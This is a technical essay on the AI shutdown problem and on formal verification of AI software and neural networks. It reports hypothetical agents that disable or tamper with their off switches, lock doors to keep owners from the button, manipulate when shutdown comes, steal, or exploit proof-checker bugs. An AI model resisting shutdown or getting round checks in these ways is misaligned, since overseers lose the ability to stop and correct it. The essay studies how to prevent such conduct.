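In the off-switch game, a robot can leave the decision to the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game, but notes that the usual formulations of the problem don't give the robot this option. It can only block its shutdown, cause it or do neither.

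Elliott Thornley published three theorems about this situation in 2024. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first. An agent can leave the button alone, lower the probability of a press or raise it, and its choice has no other effect. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
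- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It chooses by predicting what it will do at the next step and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, only what results.

Such an agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The theorem covers cases where the agent can influence the press without giving anything up.

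The second theorem concerns how often an agent has such a preference. It keeps the first two conditions and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a short run and a long run can each yield zero to five cups of coffee, and a robot prefers more cups to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The robot can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because adding a cup to either side breaks a tie. In at least 30 pairs, it prefers one length of run to the other.

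The third theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will give up something to influence whether the button is pressed, if it is patient enough to trade something now for more later. More patient agents will give up more. For example, let (4, 4) mean four cups today and four tomorrow, and (4, off) mean four cups today followed by shutdown. Suppose the robot gladly gives up one cup today for three tomorrow, so it prefers (3, 7) to (4, 4) and (4, 4) to (5, 1). Because its preferences are complete, it must consider (4, 4) at least as good as (4, off), or (4, off) at least as good as (4, 4). In the first case, it prefers (3, 7) to (4, off), so it will give up a cup today to prevent the button being pressed. In the second, it prefers (4, off) to (5, 1), so it will give up a cup today to cause the button to be pressed.

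The most useful form of the theorems for a verifier is the contrapositive, which is that an agent that always leaves the button alone must fail at least one of the conditions or lack the relevant preference. A proof of good behavior therefore has to identify which of these is true of the agent.

Thorstad thinks the last of the six conditions is the weak one. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once a person asks it to, because the request suggests that continuing is dangerous or because the agent cares about following requests. Thornley's setting contains no such request. This is a good objection to using the first theorem to predict that advanced systems will resist shutdown, but it doesn't give a verifier a positive result. Someone would still have to prove that the agent has such a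 conditional preference and that it is strong enough.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), gives up completeness by training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps in that run. A POST-agent has preferences between many runs of the same length but never between runs of different lengths.

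Here, an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A over B, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these choices, because both mint flavours would have to score the same as pistachio, yet mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint. A POST-agent's preference gaps are wider, because no improvement to a long run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

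Real actions usually lead to several possible trajectory lengths. Thornley assumes a few further conditions that competent agents should meet, chiefly that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between prospects it has no preference between. Together with POST, these conditions imply *Neutrality*. Under Neutrality, if two options give positive probability to the same lengths, and one is at least as good as the other for every length and better for some length, the agent always chooses it.

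For the coffee robot, a run is short if the stop signal arrives before the coffee is ready and long if it doesn't. Suppose disabling the switch nearly always works.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0 | 10 |
| Disabling the switch first | −1 | 9 |

Disabling the switch loses 1 whether the run is short or long, so a neutral robot leaves it alone, even though disabling it makes the long run far more likely. Any loss is enough to deter tampering here, as long as the agent has no preference between run lengths. This is an advantage over the compensation schemes, where the loss needed grows with the error in the compensation.

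Neutrality cannot settle cases in which one option is better for short runs and the other for long runs. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X if the run has length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where the sum covers all lengths that have positive probability under both options. The probabilities of the lengths are missing from the formula, but designers can build fixed weights into the utility scales. With weights of 0.2 for the short run and 0.8 for the long one, working normally is worth 8, and disabling the switch is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 9 = 7. The ordinary robot compared 8 with 9. The neutral robot behaves as if nothing it did could change the probability of a press, although it may know perfectly well that it can. It can still invest for the future, since a large gain in long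 runs can outweigh a small loss in short ones.

The theorem has two conditions that are easy to miss. First, every option must leave some chance of every run length. If disabling the switch were certain to work, as in the original model of the coffee robot, a short run would have probability 0 after disabling, so the two options would no longer cover the same lengths. The robot would then choose between them at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats a length as impossible, because no evidence could then change its mind. A verifier would have to confirm that the agent never does this, even by rounding a tiny probability down to zero.

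Second, for every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, because resisting uses time or energy that the agent could use to pursue its goal.

### Where neutral agents still resist

Thornley discusses several cases in which it does not hold. An agent that wants paperclips may build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Several independent off switches would make it unlikely that the agent blocks them all by chance.

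A harder case arises when an agent would take surviving its own resistance as a sign of its power. Suppose allowing shutdown gives 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting gives 0 in a short run and, because of this evidence, 10 in a long one. If both lengths have the same weight, Neutrality+ favours resisting, by a total of 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble effort, which would probably fail. This reply assumes that feeble resistance usually fails, so it is weaker if one well-chosen sentence is enough to stop the owner from pressing the button.

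Neutral agents can also use the trick with the broken machine, in which a robot arranges for presses to come only on bad mornings. With the weights above, the values are the same as for the ordinary robot, 6.4 for normal work and 7 with the device, after subtracting 1 for building it. The neutral robot therefore builds the device, and would do so whenever the amount subtracted was less than 1.6. Thornley accepts this weakness but argues that such devices will usually reduce the value too much or be easy to notice.

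The definition of shutdown matters too. Thornley says it can mean that the agent receives a particular signal. A robot that breaks down without receiving the signal has not been shut down in this sense, so it has reason to avoid breakdowns, as Thornley intends. In one example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50 per cent chance of being wrecked, or lose a step by waiting. If the signal will come at step 5 either way, crossing is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

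The same reasoning applies to people who get in its way. Suppose the coffee robot's owner never uses the button but pulls out the plug with probability 0.2. The shutdown signal never arrives, so all the robot's options have the same length. Working normally is worth 8 and locking the plug away is worth 9, after subtracting 1 for doing so, so the neutral robot locks it away. It gains as much from this as the ordinary robot did from disabling its switch. A verifier would have to confirm that every method people might use to stop the robot sends the signal that defines shutdown.

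### Training, and what it costs

An agent that always knows exactly which state it is in has an optimal policy that never chooses at random. To teach an agent to choose randomly between lengths, Thornley and colleagues reward it less for choosing the same length repeatedly, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. They report that this works for simple reinforcement-learning agents.

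Thorstad describes later experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds where they could collect coins and press a button to make the game longer. They scored how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available lengths with

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47 and always choosing the same length scores 0. They also compared the number of coins the agent collected with the maximum possible for the length it had chosen. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

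These results show that training can produce the pattern in simple games, but not that an agent in a kitchen would meet the theorem's conditions. POST covers every pair of runs with different lengths, including pairs where one run is vastly better, and a finite set of tests cannot cover them all. A verifier would also have to confirm the conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to acquire without special training, such as never giving anything up to shift probability between prospects the agent doesn't rank.

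Thorstad's main objection is that the method sacrifices too much performance. In one grid world, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three. A neutral agent takes the short run about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent's reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be better off with the money. Thornley's answer to this type of criticism is that the reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers staying out of jail, and the POST-agent has no corresponding preference between lengths. That makes the agent consistent, but its owner may still care a great deal whether the run is long enough for the agent to do its job, such as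 making coffee.

Thornley concedes a related problem. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is then shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That answer is reasonable if the damage is small, but the proof of neutrality places no limit on the damage.

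### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2025) consider the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent has no reason to preserve itself, and its designers can get it to work by switching it off once the work is done. Thornley doubts that such agents would be very useful.

Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 for being switched off, minus 1 for every minute it waits. Fetching coffee takes five minutes, after which its owner presses the off button, so the robot gets 5. If it pours water over her keyboard, she presses the button within a minute and it gets 9. Letting the robot press its own button would remove the reason to ruin the keyboard, but the robot would then press it immediately, without fetching coffee.

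A proof that the robot's utility function rewards nothing but shutdown would therefore be only a small part of the verification. The verifier would also have to show that doing the job is a better way for the robot to get switched off than any threat, trick or act of sabotage available to it. That depends on how its owner would react to each.

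## Verifying the program code, and what symbolic execution shows

The theorems above concern mathematical descriptions of agents, but a robot runs software, which may contain mistakes that the mathematics doesn't. Researchers have proved that programs as large as an operating-system kernel meet their specifications. For the coffee robot's reward function, the proof is very short, but it covers less of the robot's behaviour than one might expect.

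### Four paths through a reward function

Suppose the robot's software scores each outcome with this function:

```
function reward(delivered, disabled, running):
    r = 0
    if delivered: r = r + 10
    if disabled:  r = r - 1
    return r
```

The input `running` records whether the robot is switched on. The function receives it but never uses it.

At the first "if", a symbolic execution tool splits the run in two, one with coffee delivered and one without. Each of these splits again at the second "if", which gives four paths.

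| Coffee delivered | Switch disabled | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 10 |
| yes | yes | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | −1 |

To show that the function never rewards being switched on, the verifier needs a specification that compares two runs:

reward(d, s, on) = reward(d, s, off) for all d and s,

where d stands for `delivered` and s for `disabled`. The tool executes the function twice with the same d and s, once with the robot on and once with it off. Four paths in each run make 16 combinations, but 12 of them are contradictory, because they need d or s to be both true and false. For the other four, a constraint solver looks for values that make the two rewards differ. It would need 10 ≠ 10, 9 ≠ 9, 0 ≠ 0 or −1 ≠ −1, so it reports that no such values exist. Since the paths cover every possible input, this is a proof.

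Eight ordinary tests would have done the same job, because the function has only three yes-or-no inputs. Symbolic execution is more useful when inputs are numbers. If a programmer added a bonus for still being on after exactly 4,097 cups, random tests would probably miss it, but the solver would find it from the condition cups = 4097. According to *The Making of Lean* (de Moura, 2025), the solver Z3 helped bug-finding tools such as Microsoft's SAGE catch thousands of defects.

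The result also depends on which variable represents the robot being on. Suppose the function adds 2 whenever the motors have power. The motors have power only while the robot is on, but the function passes the check because it doesn't read `running`. The solver finds the problem only if the verifier adds the assumption that the motors have power only when `running` is true.

### Adding the planner

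The same tool can prove that disabling the switch never increases the reward. Disabling it lowers the reward from 10 to 9 if the coffee is delivered, and from 0 to −1 if it isn't. The code also never rewards being on. The planner that uses this code still disables the switch when the press probability is 0.2, because leaving the switch working gives an expected reward of 8, while disabling it gives a certain 9.

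Both checks hold `delivered` fixed while changing another input. In the kitchen, switching the robot off prevents the delivery, so `running` and `delivered` change together. That connection is in the planner's world model, not in the reward function.

A verifier can also run the planner symbolically. The solver may then find that the robot disables the switch when p, the probability that its owner will press it, is 0.2. If the verifier assumes that p is at most 0.1, no such value exists and the check succeeds. Code verification can therefore show that this planner won't disable the switch, but only by assuming a limit on how likely the owner is to press it.

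Longer runs are harder to check with symbolic execution because each step multiplies the number of paths by four. A program that adds up the reward over ten steps has 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million. A theorem prover avoids this by using induction, which covers runs of any length with one short argument. If the total so far doesn't depend on `running`, and neither does the next step's reward, then the new total doesn't either.

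### A verified kernel

The best-known example of theorem proving for ordinary software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line of code. The whole project, including designing and programming the kernel, took about 25 person-years.

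The central theorem is that the C code behaves as its specification requires in every situation the model allows. This rules out entire classes of error, such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. seL4's *Verification* lists further proofs, including one that programs cannot leak information to each other.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions for all this. The main ones are:

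- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly, bypassing the processor. Anyone who uses such devices has to verify their drivers too.
- For the proof about leaks, the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

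The proof also relies on the logic being consistent and the proof checker being right, but seL4's developers consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems. They add that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and that people have to check these by other means.

The hardware assumption is reasonable for a computer in a locked cabinet. It is less safe for a robot with an arm, which could tamper with the hardware by cutting the wire to its off switch. A proof about the kernel would still be valid after the cut, but its assumptions would no longer describe the robot.

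### Where verified systems failed

Studies of verified systems can partly show how much such assumptions matter in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. All three came with machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

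| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each read would return a complete message, and crashed when it received half of one |
| Specification | 2 | A test repeated a condition that the program had just checked, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool missed the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |

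Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

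The other specification bug is more relevant to the off switch. IronFleet's code ignored repeated copies of a request so that a server wouldn't carry it out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. A stop routine could have the same problem. If the specification requires only the planner to stop, someone could delete the line that stops the motors without invalidating the proof.

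The connecting code matters as much in a robot. A camera program determines when `delivered` is true, and a driver turns the output "stop" into a command to the motors. If the driver crashes because the stop message arrives in two halves, a proof about the planner is little help.

### What one can prove about an AI system's software

These methods could establish several useful facts about the software that runs an AI system.

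| Property | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is computed as written | The function returns the four values above on every input | Whether `delivered` is true only when there is coffee |
| A stop signal halts the process | The process ends within a set time of receiving the signal | Whether the signal arrives, and whether another copy is running |
| Memory is isolated | The planner cannot change the memory of the program that handles stopping | What the planner tells the owner, or does with its arm |
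| The weights are unaltered | The network's numbers match the approved ones, and no instruction changes them | Whether the approved weights lead to good behaviour |

The stop signal needs particular care because "the process eventually stops" is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, on a detailed model of the processor. They proved safety properties, which are claims that nothing bad ever happens, but not liveness properties. Their theorem restricts what the system may output, so a system that outputs nothing would also satisfy it. Adding a deadline turns the stopping requirement into a safety property, but the verifier then needs a model of how long each operation takes.

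Their theorem also covers an unverified program running in a sandbox. The program cannot corrupt the kernel or modify files it has no permission to change, but it can print anything on the console. An AI system in the same position could not overwrite the stop routine, but it could still try to persuade its owner not to stop it.

Isolation is still worth having. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and officials ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security measures. One aim is to prevent a system from copying itself to another computer without permission. A proof that it cannot do so would rule out one way of producing the copy without a button.

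### The weights as data

The software that calculates a trained network's outputs is called the inference code. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a few simple functions. A verifier can prove that the code does this correctly, but the proof doesn't show which action the network will select.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it receives the press probability p and calculates

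score = w × p + b.

The robot disables the switch if the score is above 0. With w = 10, b = −1 and a press probability p of 0.2, the score is 1, so the robot disables the switch. With b = −3 instead, the score is −1 and the robot leaves the switch alone. The code is the same in both cases. The proof that the code calculates w × p + b correctly holds for all values of w, b and p, so it cannot be used to tell the two robots apart.

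The same proof stays valid after retraining, however much the robot's behaviour changes. A proof about behaviour covers only one set of weights, so a proof that the weights are unaltered helps by showing that the robot is running the verified network. By itself, that proof would hold just as well if the weights were bad.

### How AI changed the cost of proofs

The 25 person-years behind seL4 help explain why few programs come with proofs. AI systems began to change this in 2025 and 2026. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proof tasks from systems software written in the language Rust. With a specially designed agent, GPT-5 solved 56 per cent of the tasks for $0.52 each. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* describes its cost as too high for many developers.

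AI models made uneven progress in proving code correct in early 2026. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct. The researchers guided it and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the proof. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two models failed to prove a representative theorem from the seL4 microkernel, even after several rounds of corrections based on the prover's error messages.

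By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had a far better result, reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes each. The model may have seen the original proofs in training, though Kan and colleagues report that its proofs were different except in trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. In the main test, people had already written every definition and every statement to be proved.

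Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a complete kernel, xv6, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. That includes the time to build their framework, and would be a little over half a person-year if both of them had worked on nothing else. Comparing this with seL4's 25 person-years somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because xv6 already existed, while the seL4 figure includes designing a kernel and developing new techniques. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6's 6,657 lines of code, and their proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of code.

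Estimates in dollars vary widely:

- *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4's history by another agent's average of $12.60 per problem. That gives $0.9 million to $1.8 million, but it is an extrapolation from benchmarks, and nobody has repeated the seL4 proof this way.
- Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, had two models write, prove and then speed up the same three programs. At list prices, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $1,026 and took 21 hours, while GPT-6 Astra cost $47 and took 33 minutes.
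- *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports a method that chooses more carefully which goals to work on. It reduced costs by up to 30.9 per cent compared with the strongest alternative.

The cheaper programs in the Djinnlang test were also much slower. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, the optimized version by GPT-6 Astra took 47.8 seconds and the one by Claude Fable 5.1 took 0.13 seconds. Both passed verification because the specification included no speed requirement. A slow stop routine could also pass if its specification included no deadline.

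When nobody reads the proofs that AI systems write, only the proof checker can catch errors in them. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A second, independent checker lacked this bug but had another, and a single proof could exploit both. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more such problems, which AI systems had helped to find. These were rare flaws in a small program, but they matter more if the system writing the proof might have an incentive to get it accepted by any means.

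### What people still have to write

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, distinguish verification, which checks whether one built the system right, from validation, which checks whether one built the right system. AI-written proofs make verification less work, but validation still requires someone to decide what the system should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, an article about start-ups that want to prove software free of bugs, also points out that someone has to write the specification first. Kaashoek and Zeldovich let agents write the proofs and intermediate specifications, but were heavily involved in designing those specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

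A tool can catch some mistakes in a specification. Henniger and colleagues require each specification to be unambiguous, meaning that any two programs that satisfy it must give the same output for the same input. "The reward doesn't depend on `running`" is ambiguous, because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and so does one that returns 1,000 for disabling the switch. An unambiguous specification would have to state all four rewards. While writing the specification for their own compiler, Henniger and colleagues found four mistakes this way, each because a required proof turned out to be impossible.

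A consistent mistake produces no such warning. If the programmer writes +1 instead of −1 for disabling the switch, the specification is still unambiguous, and an AI system can write code that provably follows it.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for gaps in a specification by deliberately damaging the program and checking whether verification still succeeds. For one function in IronFleet, it needed 8,015 attempts on average to reproduce the missing requirement about repeated requests. Such searches become more practical as repairing and rechecking the proof after each change takes less computation. But someone has to judge what the search finds. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this gap, IronFleet's developers confirmed it but did not consider it a bug, because they had never meant the specification to include that requirement.

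## Verifying a trained neural network

A proof about inference code holds for any weights, so it can't show how a particular robot behaves. To find that out, a verifier analyzes the function that one set of trained weights computes. This works well for small networks.

### A network with two units

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or *ReLUs*. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a total x, then outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

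Suppose two of them control whether the coffee robot stops. The network receives b, which is 1 if the stop signal is on and 0 if it is off, and d, the share of the robot's route that still lies ahead. It calculates

h₁ = ReLU(2d − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5 + 0.5d)

z = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5

and the robot continues whenever z is positive. The specification is that when b = 1, z is at most 0 for every d from 0 to 1.

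The verifier gives a constraint solver the three equations together with b = 1, 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and z > 0. If the solver shows that no numbers satisfy all of these constraints, it has proved the specification. Without the ReLUs, this would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables. Each ReLU adds the condition that either its total is negative and its output is 0, or its total is at least 0 and its output equals the total.

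The cheapest way to avoid these choices is to push ranges of values through the network, which is called interval bound propagation. With b = 1, the total 2d − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The total 0.5 + 0.5d lies between 0.5 and 1, and so does h₂. Combining the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ gives

z ≤ 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

This bound is correct but inconclusive, because it is above 0. No input gives z = 0.5, since h₁ reaches 1 only at d = 1 and h₂ falls to 0.5 only at d = 0. The intervals bound h₁ and h₂ separately, so they don't capture how the two units vary together.

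Splitting the problem at d = 0.5, where h₁ switches on, restores it:

- For d up to 0.5, h₁ is 0 and z = −0.5 − d, which is highest at d = 0.
- For d from 0.5, h₁ is 2d − 1 and z = d − 1.5, which is highest at d = 1.

The highest value is −0.5 in both cases, so the robot always stops when the signal is on.

More refined tools keep each bound as a straight line instead of a single number. For inputs from −1 to 1, a ReLU's output never rises above the line that joins its end points. For h₁ that line is d, so h₁ ≤ d. Since 2h₂ is exactly 1 + d, z is at most d − (1 + d) + 0.5 = −0.5, and the proof needs no split. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so tools combine bounding with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, discard every case that the bounds settle, split the remaining cases and repeat until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run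 out of time.

### What happened before the signal

The proof assumes b = 1 and doesn't cover how b gets its value. Suppose the network has another output, w = h₁ − 1, and the robot locks the kitchen door when w is positive. With the signal off, h₁ is 2d, so the robot locks the door during the first half of its route. Its owner can't reach the button, so b stays at 0 and the robot fetches the coffee. With the signal on, h₁ is never above 1, so the robot never locks the door.

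The proof that the robot stops when b = 1 is still correct, but while the door is locked it guarantees no more than a vacuous proof would. A verifier could also check w and would immediately find the counterexample b = 0, d = 1, but someone first has to think of the door. A robot with an arm and a voice has many other ways to keep b at 0.

### Paths through a network

A symbolic execution tool treats a ReLU as an "if" statement with two branches. A path through the network is a list of which units are on and which are off. The network is linear along each path, so a solver can easily find the highest z. The two-unit network has four paths, but only two are possible when b = 1, because h₂ is then always on.

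The number of paths doubles with each ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most are usually impossible, as half were in the example, but the tool has to determine which.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to verify for a different reason. They mostly use smooth functions, which have no branches, so one pass through the network may be a single path, but the formula for that path is far from linear and very hard for a solver to handle. Choosing the next word fragment, or token, adds branches again. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens.

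### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Until 2017, specialized tools could verify networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right".

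Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into two cases for a unit only after correcting that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

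They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, even for specifications that only set linear limits on the inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

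The result for each clause is 1 if any of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier checks whether any input makes the sum equal to n. A verifier that could do this quickly for every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Any given method is likely to fail on some networks, though a particular network may still be easy to verify.

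The results for ACAS Xu were mixed in a way that is typical of verification:

- In the 42 networks tested, Reluplex proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead.
- Another property, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slower, took a total of four and a half days to prove for 41 networks. The tool ran out of time on the other four.
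- In one network it found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
- Thirty-five networks violated a specification that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The specification was too strict.

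Reluplex used rounded decimal arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but conceded that this did not guarantee soundness.

### How far verifiers have come

A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants chose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the next edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit.

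Verification tools have improved considerably on the aircraft networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

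The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a larger image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone clearly doesn't determine how hard a verification problem is. The VGG16 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and changing only a few pixels leaves most units firmly on or off. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the test-set organizers removed images that a simple method could verify.

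Even the largest network in the table is small by current standards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers. Some openly released models have since reached about a trillion.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but accuracy suffers. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained this way. One had to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 per cent that no such change would alter the correct label. For a similar network that had to tolerate changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

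The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winner had one, in a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. These counts may miss some false proofs, because the competition can detect one only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organizers know the answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues therefore set a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate checker could examine.

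### Why transformers are harder

A transformer uses *attention* to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns the resulting scores into proportions. A verifier has to enclose each step between simpler bounds, and looseness in one step's bounds carries over into the next.

Verification still requires a lot of simplification, as the vision transformers in the competition show. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The specification allows each colour value to change by one step out of 255, which a person would not notice. α,β-CROWN verified 61.5 per cent of the problems, with a limit of 100 seconds for each.

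Another tool, ACT, reported that it had verified all 200. The organizers had already excluded nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "verified" might also have scored 100 per cent. On a different test set, ACT gave faulty answers on seven of the eight problems whose specification was false. Its result for the transformers therefore needs independent confirmation.

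Researchers are also working on tighter bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses abstraction refinement, a general technique that starts with a rough approximation of a system and makes it more precise where it is too loose.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The proof with straight lines needed no split because 2h₂ grows exactly as fast as the upper bound on h₁. Someone who notices this about the two-unit network can replace a search through cases with one line of algebra. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such explanations in real networks by working out from their weights which algorithms they have learned.

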